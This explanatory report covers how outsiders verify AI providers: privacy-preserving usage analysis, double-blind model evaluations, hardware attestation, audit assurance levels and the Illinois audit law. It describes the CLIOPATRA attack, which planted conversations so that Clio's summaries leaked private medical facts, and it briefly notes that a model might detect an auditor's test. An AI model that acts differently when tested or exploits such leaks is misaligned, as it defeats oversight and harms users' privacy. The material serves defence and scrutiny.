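In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, use the tool for their own studies (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). The researchers wrote the questions, Anthropic ran them on roughly 250,000 conversations per group, and the researchers received only the resulting categories and figures. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, safety, confidential information and accuracy, but it couldn't block findings for being unwelcome. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in more than half of the conversations it studied.

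Neither the researchers nor their readers can check that figure against the conversations, and Anthropic admits that this makes errors hard to catch. The wording of a question can cause such errors. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a criticism of every conversation, Claude will supply one even when nothing went wrong. If the lender asked "What did the assistant get wrong in this chat?", the results would suggest a mistake in every chat. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading categories.

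The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Some questions worked well there but gave misleading results on Claude's traffic, because people use the two services differently. A provider could test its questions better by asking some of its own customers for permission to read their chats, although those who agree may not be typical.

Anthropic also had the summaries tested for privacy. Researchers at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users from the material Anthropic planned to publish. They identified no one, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. As a result, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum sizes substantially.

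In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio. They mixed invented medical chats with public ones and added conversations designed to make the system leak. The summaries revealed private medical facts from some of the invented chats, and the AI privacy check flagged none of these leaks. The attack worked on far fewer chats as the dataset grew, but it still worked on a few when the dataset held 100,000 chats.

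Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but impractical. An outsider would have to plant conversations without knowing the researchers' questions or the sampling dates, and those conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people they know, might have the missing details. The Imperial College test is good evidence that an ordinary reader can't identify users from this release, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because the testers examined finished summaries and couldn't influence what went into them.

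### Summaries with a formal guarantee

Tamkin and colleagues rejected differential privacy for Clio because it is hard to apply to free text. Urania, a research system from Google, avoids this problem by withholding the conversations from the model that writes the summaries. It groups the conversations with a differentially private method, adds noise to the size of each group and drops the small groups. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and passes only the most common keywords to the model that writes the summary.

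This protection costs a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. Adding up the ε values of all the steps gives these results:

| Total ε | Share of topics found |
|---|---|
| No privacy | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Even the strictest setting has an ε ten times that of the missed-payments count. An AI judge preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but a summary can read well and still leave out most of what people talked about. The judge also gave both kinds very low marks.

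The guarantee covers single conversations, not people. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that someone with several conversations can affect both the grouping and the statistics of several groups. Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. It was much less reliable than against Clio when ε was 25, but it still worked reliably in some set-ups when ε was 50, so the formal guarantee helps only if ε is small enough.

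### Google's provably private insights

Urania's users still have to trust the company that holds their chats. Google has gone further with the Recorder app on its Pixel phones, which transcribes and summarises what people record. Cheu and colleagues explain how the system handles a transcript:

1. The phone encrypts the transcript and attaches a list of the programs that may process it.
2. A key service gives the decryption key only to those programs. The service and the programs all run in trusted execution environments, so Google's staff can't look inside.
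3. A small language model, Gemma 3 4B, answers a question about the transcript, such as whether it is a reminder or a business meeting.
4. Another program counts the answers, adds noise and releases only the noisy counts.

Before uploading anything, the phone checks that the key service's software and the list of permitted programs appear in a public log. Google publishes the source code, so outsiders can rebuild the programs and confirm that they match the log. Analysts can ask the model any question, even one aimed at a single person, because the noise hides the effect of any one upload.

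*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) reports an ε of 1 for each user, but the technical paper by Cheu and colleagues describes a more limited guarantee. The system treats each upload as a separate unit, so the guarantee covers a whole person only if Google controls how often that person's phone uploads. The guarantee also assumes that Google and the processor maker don't conspire, and it doesn't cover some indirect leaks, such as those through program timing and the length of encrypted files.

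The noise is a minor source of error here. At ε = 1, it typically changes a simple count by between one and two, whereas a model that misreads 2% of 100,000 transcripts puts 2,000 in the wrong category. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) says that the system still ran only on ordinary processors, with the same small model, and handled up to roughly 100,000 inputs per batch. A model of that size can probably tell a reminder from a meeting, but it would be less reliable at judging whether a loan assistant had explained a fee correctly. The counts also include only people who switched on the "Improve for everyone" setting, and they may not be typical users.

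| System | What it finds | What it loses | Whom users have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | Unexpected patterns, described in words | Rare events, and any mathematical limit on leaks | Anthropic, and the models that remove private details |
| Urania | Common topics, described through keywords | Most topics at strict settings | The company that holds the chats |
| Google's system | Counts of answers to chosen questions | Anything nobody thought to ask about | The processor's maker, and whoever checks the published code |

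Clio would be most useful to the lender for discovering unknown problems with the assistant. Google's approach would be better for publishing a figure about a known problem, such as how often customers ask the same question twice.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. If they send the questions through a provider's API, the provider can read them, and they may end up in the training data for its next model. If the provider gives the auditors its model weights instead, it risks having them stolen. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test in which neither the questions nor the weights had to be revealed to the other side.

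Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested it with unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions about harmful content in a local context.

In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, one party starts PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined, on a machine with a trusted execution environment. Both parties ask the machine for a signed fingerprint of its software and compare it with the version they expect. The developer then uploads its encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the questions. The machine runs only code that both have approved and sends the results to the agreed recipients.

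Approving the code is difficult because each side may want to keep some of its own code secret. PySyft lets a party hide parts of a program if those parts use only functions from an approved list. None of these functions can send data out of the machine, so the other side knows the hidden code can't leak anything.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditors never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind never saw the questions or answers. A 2024 rehearsal with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute used GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset, so neither the model nor the test data was secret.

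Trask and colleagues report gaps in the 2026 test. AVERI could not inspect everything, because replacing all of Google's proprietary code with open-source equivalents would have taken too much engineering, but it accepted the set-up anyway. Outsiders also can't rebuild the machine's operating system exactly. The machine was in Google's own cloud, and the parties relied on a Google service to verify the signed fingerprint. The arrangement protects well against test questions leaking into training data by accident, but much less against a developer determined to cheat, because Google supplied the model, the machine and the service that verified the machine.

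If the lender's auditor kept the test questions secret, the provider could not train on them or send them to a better model. But the test covers only the model the provider uploaded, so the auditor would still need evidence that the assistant runs on the same weights in daily use.

The same software can protect a dataset. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 pilot run by the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against terrorist content online. Outside researchers used OpenMined's tools to study the video platform Dailymotion's private data on which videos it had shown to users. A regulator could study the lender's refusals in a similar way, without copying anyone's file. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code reviews take up most of the effort in such projects, and that computing power is no longer the main obstacle.

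### What "your data is private" tells a user

An applicant who reads "your data is private" on the lender's website can't tell which of these methods, if any, the lender or its provider uses. The phrase would fit both a company that encrypts chats so that its staff can never open them and one that lets staff read any chat its software flags. Recorder comes closest to checking the promise on the user's behalf, because the phone uploads only if the server's software is in the public log. But the phone's owner doesn't see this check, and has to hope that an expert has read the published code.

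Trask and colleagues would like AI services to show a symbol like the padlock that browsers display for an encrypted connection. No such symbol exists yet, and a single padlock would look the same for a company that can't read a chat and one that promises not to. For now, the applicant can ask the lender who is able to decrypt the chat and when staff may read it. If the lender mentions differential privacy, the applicant should also ask for the value of ε and whether it covers one conversation or everything the applicant has ever written.

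## Where software needs hardware and institutions

The lender's provider could publish a signed manifest, keep a tamper-evident log and still answer applicants from a machine that no outsider can inspect. A zero-knowledge proof can tie an answer to a committed model, but it doesn't show which machine did the work or who could read the loan application on it. Software also can't show that the provider has handed over every relevant record, and it gives the provider no reason to hand over any. Secure hardware can help identify what a machine is running. Outsiders depend mostly on auditors, contracts and laws for complete records and cooperation.

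### Attestation, step by step

A processor encrypts the memory of its trusted execution environment, so the operating system and the cloud company's own software can't read it. In *attestation*, the hardware signs a statement of which software it has loaded there. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes using this for public agencies that score grant applications with a language model. With the lender's assistant, an exchange could work like this:

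1. When the isolated area starts, the processor hashes what it loads: the program that runs the model, the weights, the system prompt and the settings. The result is a single fingerprint, M, called the *measurement*.
2. The applicant's app sends a fresh random number, N. The processor signs M, N and the time with a key certified by the chip's manufacturer.
3. The app checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, confirms that N is the number it sent, and compares M with the value in the provider's published manifest.
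4. If everything matches, the app encrypts the loan application so that only the isolated area can open it, and sends it.

The random number stops the provider from reusing an old report from a machine that once ran the right software. In Bicakci's design, the isolated area also signs the output together with hashes of the application and the model's input. If an employee changed a score afterwards, the signature would no longer match.

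A matching fingerprint is useful only if someone trustworthy has examined what it identifies. Cai and colleagues point out that outsiders need open-source serving software and a reliable way to get the correct hash of the weights. If the weights are secret, an auditor has to inspect them and confirm the hash. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the organisation that runs the system maintains the list of approved values, and would prefer a regulator or another independent body to do it.

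### Overheads and attacks

Cai and colleagues measured the cost in 2025 with an eight-billion-weight Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 processor:

| | Without protection | With protection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, 1 request at a time | 117 tokens/s | 99 tokens/s | −15% |
| Output, 64 requests at once | 971 tokens/s | 943 tokens/s | −3% |
| Wait for first token, 1 request | 65 ms | 71 ms | +9% |
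| Wait for first token, 64 requests | 68 ms | 79 ms | +16% |

The 3% loss matters most to commercial services, which handle many requests at once and charge by the token. An applicant wouldn't notice an extra 11 milliseconds. But these figures come from a small model on a single processor, and Bicakci notes that long inputs and heavy data traffic can raise the overhead, so the provider of a larger model would have to measure its own.

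Attestation replaces some of the trust in the provider with trust in the chip's manufacturer, the chip's firmware and the service that verifies the signatures, all of which can fail. Other software on the same machine may be able to infer secrets from the timing of memory accesses, and someone with measuring equipment may be able to infer them from the processor's power use. Manufacturers' updates only partly prevent such leaks. An attacker who obtained a signing key could produce valid reports for software that never ran.

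Physical attacks are a particular concern when the provider is the suspect, because the machine may be in the provider's own building. Bicakci thinks a state with detailed knowledge of the chips might be able to forge reports, and suggests using hardware from several manufacturers for high-stakes decisions. Using several manufacturers would make forgery harder only if the lender required matching reports from more than one manufacturer's hardware.

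### Where attestation is available

The large AI companies had barely begun to offer attestation with their models in May 2026, when Ansari collected their documentation. Google Cloud rented out protected machines and ran an attestation service, but its interface for Gemini didn't offer attested answers. Amazon had secure enclaves, but its model service, Bedrock, didn't make them available to customers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented such a service, although Anthropic had published in 2025 a paper on the design of such systems.

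Bicakci gives Microsoft's Azure as a commercial example, though Ansari's review left it out. Its service runs a language model inside a protected virtual machine and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. Google's private analytics for the Recorder app and the double-blind evaluation of August 2026 also relied on trusted execution environments.

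The lender could therefore rent a protected machine and run an open model on it. As of May, though, it couldn't get attested answers if it used Claude or GPT directly through the developer. Ansari estimates that attested answers are roughly two to three years from general use and blames the delay on companies' product decisions, since the technology already exists. If the overhead for large models is close to 3%, the extra computing is a weak excuse for the delay, though the engineering work may still be considerable.

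### Three kinds of evidence for one claim

Suppose the lender claims, "In June, fewer than 2% of the assistant's answers gave a wrong interest rate, fee or deadline." At the end of May, an auditor asks the assistant 1,000 new questions, chosen to resemble what applicants ask, and finds eight errors. The 95% interval for the error rate is about 0.4% to 1.6%. On its own, this result applies only to whichever system answered the auditor.

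The auditor's requests use attestation, which ties the audit result to a system with a known measurement, M. The provider records M in a dated entry in a public log. Throughout June, each applicant's app accepts an answer only if it comes with a valid attestation report whose measurement matches the log's current entry. The accepted answers therefore come from the same weights, prompt and software that the auditor tested.

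Each kind of evidence prevents a different deception:

| If this were missing | The provider could |
|---|---|
| Attestation | Log the tested system and answer applicants with a cheaper one |
| Public log | Give the auditor one approved measurement and applicants another |
| Behavioural test | Faithfully run a system that often gets fees wrong |

If the provider edits the system prompt on June 12, the measurement changes, and the apps reject the provider's answers until it logs the new measurement. Anyone reading the log can then see that the May test doesn't cover the rest of June.

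The claim could still be false if applicants ask harder questions than the auditor did, if the model detected the test, or if the price list it looks up is out of date. Bicakci proposes a similar combination of signed records, a public log and separate audits for quality and bias, but the paper reports no trial of it.

### Why auditors need inside access

Attestation covers only the machines and software that a company chooses to include. It can't reveal a second model that the company uses internally, or show whether managers ignored a warning before a release. In their January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information wouldn't solve this. Much of the evidence is too sensitive or too technical to publish usefully. Public reports rarely describe a test in enough detail for readers to judge whether its result applies elsewhere, or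 whether the company softened or withheld bad results. The company writing the report also has a commercial interest in releasing the model.

They also argue that an auditor can be right about one system and wrong about the company, which they call an *abstraction error*. For example, an auditor might approve the public model while a partner uses a version with fewer safeguards, or find the public interface secure while the servers that store the weights are easy to break into. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

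The argument is sound. But several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from more audits, so their estimates of cost and readiness deserve some caution.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit report is easy to misread if it doesn't say how hard the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this:

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | Can find | Can miss |
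|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some access to model internals, test logs, interviews across the company | Carelessness, cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed systems, sophisticated fraud |
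| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | White-box access to every model, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large secret training runs | Compromised monitoring or hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

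At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one customers receive. At AAL-3, they also account for the company's computing power, so that a large undisclosed training run would show up as missing processor time. AAL-4 is meant to catch a determined and well-funded cheat. Several independent teams would watch the company, and inspectors would take apart sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think countries such as the United States and China might need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety.

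They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an audit would give the lender some evidence about whether the provider's staff read customers' data. An AAL-1 auditor would read the privacy policy and ask a few key people who is responsible for it, while an AAL-2 auditor would compare the policy with what staff in several departments say they do.

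The proposal covers only companies that develop frontier models or significantly extend those models' capabilities. If the lender only adds a prompt and a price list to a rented model, its assistant needs a separate audit.

### Why AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible

The first of the three reasons Brundage and colleagues give is completeness, because an auditor has to know that nothing important is missing. Important changes can leave very little trace, as when someone switches off a safety feature in moments or carries a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. METR found at OpenAI that the choice of records can change an investigation's findings even when the company cooperates. Brundage and colleagues suggest financial rewards for whistleblowers, better accounting of computing power, and proofs of how a company trained its models.

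The second is a conflict between transparency and security, familiar from arms control. The records that would convince an outsider often contain the secrets that the company most needs to protect. One remedy is to vet the auditors and let each see only part of the material. Another is to use software that computes the answer to an agreed question without revealing the data. The double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in August 2026 was real progress on this.

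The third problem is that the company keeps changing its systems after the auditor has checked them. Regulators already place inspectors permanently inside large banks and American nuclear plants, and AI auditors could work the same way. A data centre could also send out agreed measurements through a *data diode*, a one-way link that can't carry commands back in. An auditor could then confirm that the processors were still serving a known model and hadn't been switched to training a new one.

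### Cost, secrecy and who pays

For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. A start-up could be unable to afford even AAL-1, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some might abandon a product because of the cost. They propose reserving the expensive levels for the most advanced developers and automating what they can. But they expect that auditors may need more computing power as the risks grow, which could cancel out the savings. Staff are also scarce, as they estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI.

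Companies also worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Proposed precautions include work on company premises, monitored computers, contracts that make auditors liable for leaks, and teams whose members each see only part of the material. Companies already share secrets in similar ways during mergers. These precautions suit most documents, but model weights are harder to protect because a single leaked copy would let a thief run the model without any of its safeguards. That risk is a good reason to use the controlled interface that Casper and colleagues describe.

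The objection about payment is harder to answer. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client, and Brundage and colleagues blame this arrangement for "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They would forbid fees that depend on the result, require a waiting period when people move between auditors and developers, and create a body to inspect the auditors themselves. Other industries often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once one client supplies 10% or 15% of its revenue. This limit would be difficult to meet with so few frontier developers, since an auditing firm that earned all its income equally from five of them would get 20% from each.

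Brundage and colleagues would require funding for AAL-3 audits to come from a source other than the audited company, such as insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry-wide levy. There is little evidence about which of these works, and they decline to recommend one. Until someone settles this, readers should check who paid for an audit before relying on it.

A company may also refuse to take part in an audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, and governments to require audits before buying AI for uses such as health care and defence. Insurers and business customers could make similar demands. The main argument for making audits compulsory is that these pressures would have little effect on a developer that deals with none of these groups, and that a company that skips audits saves money its rivals have to spend.

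### The Illinois audit law

Illinois became the first US state to do so with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Northern Public Radio's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The act applies to "large frontier developers", which Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* defines as companies that train frontier models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

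From January 1, 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that crosses the threshold later has 90 days before the duty begins. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. The developer may impose its own security and confidentiality rules on the auditor. The audit report must address whether the developer substantially complied. The law also covers auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general oversee and enforce the law.

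The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for its safety framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the framework's subjects, which include catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models. Before Illinois acted, Brundage and colleagues observed that laws of this kind mostly require a company to have safety policies and set few standards for their content. If that is true of the Illinois law, a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it carefully. A loan applicant also won't learn much from the audits, since the law addresses catastrophic risks rather than wrong fees or unfair refusals.

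One provision could help with completeness by giving employees somewhere to report that their company withheld a file from the auditor. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting process for employees and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Covered employees can also call a state hotline.

Neither California nor New York requires independent audits. DLA Piper (2026) reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have circulated a draft bill that would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large frontier developers. Virginia has ordered officials to study whether such a system is feasible.

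### Twenty mechanisms and four kinds of adversary

Illinois can compel a company within its jurisdiction to open its files, but it cannot compel a foreign government that runs its own models. In the September 2026 review, Ansari examined how well twenty mechanisms for overseeing deployed AI would withstand different adversaries. Six monitor a system, seven verify claims about it, and seven restrict what it can do.

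Fifteen of the twenty methods rely on technology already in commercial use, including token counts, output filters, rate limits and signed tool calls. This is a low bar, since reporting test results meets it just because companies publish them, even though no outsider can verify them cryptographically. Of the other five, attestation and a method for classifying workloads need further integration. Zero-knowledge proofs and hardware certificates for individual answers need more research, and energy monitoring for each answer is still an idea.

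Ansari then rated each mechanism against developers, deployers, users and people who fine-tune a model, at three levels of capability. The number of mechanisms rated adequate falls quickly as the adversary gets stronger:

| Adversary's capability | Adequate against a user | Adequate against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High (state level) | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

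Most of the mechanisms depend on meters and filters in commercial platforms, which a state can avoid by running models on its own machines. Ansari rates 17 of the 20 mechanisms inadequate against such a deployer and gives partial credit to the other three (attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits). A state might still steal the signing keys or compromise the service that checks attestations.

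Ansari's individual ratings are debatable. Ansari rates zero-knowledge proofs inadequate against a state because no company sells them, but gives attestation partial credit on the assumption that companies will soon offer it with their models. Ansari also rates attestation adequate against a deployer of medium capability but not against a weaker one, which is hard to explain. The overall pattern is still convincing, because a government that owns the machines can leave some of them out of any inspection.

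The lender's provider is a company, so the other two rows are more relevant. Only attestation and signed tool calls remain adequate against a medium-capability deployer. Both depend on cryptographic keys, whereas a deployer can switch off a filter on a system it runs itself.

### Hardware, auditors or tests without permission

Researchers disagree about which approach outsiders should rely on. Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most robust defence against model substitution. They concluded in 2025 that no software test available to users could reliably catch a determined provider. Newer tests catch full substitution much more reliably, but a provider that replaces only a small share of its answers can often still go undetected.

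Brundage and colleagues put more weight on people with deep access. They worry about what a company does out of public view, such as running a dangerous model internally or ignoring its own release rules. Attestation of the public service would reveal none of that. Their AAL-4 still depends on hardware, but they want auditors to decide where to look.

Other researchers build tests that need no permission, because the providers most likely to cheat are the least likely to cooperate. Researchers sent ordinary requests to the unofficial resellers and caught them selling one model under another's name. Those resellers had no reason to install attestation or invite an auditor. Journalists and rejected applicants can do the same kind of testing. But these tests can't show what happens to an applicant's data, and a provider that recognises the tester can pass them dishonestly.

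The disagreement is largely about whether the provider will cooperate. If it will, attestation is better than outside testing for checking which model answered, because it can cover every answer instead of a sample. If it won't, testing without permission may be all an outsider can do, and a failed test is a good reason for a regulator or customer to demand more evidence. Neither method would show whether staff read customers' chats from a copy kept elsewhere, so checking that still requires an auditor who can question the staff.

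The lender is in a better position than its applicants because it can make cooperation a condition of the contract. It can test the service before signing, then ask for attested answers, notice of every configuration change and the right to send in an auditor. If the provider refuses, the lender can choose another, which becomes much harder once its loan business depends on the assistant.
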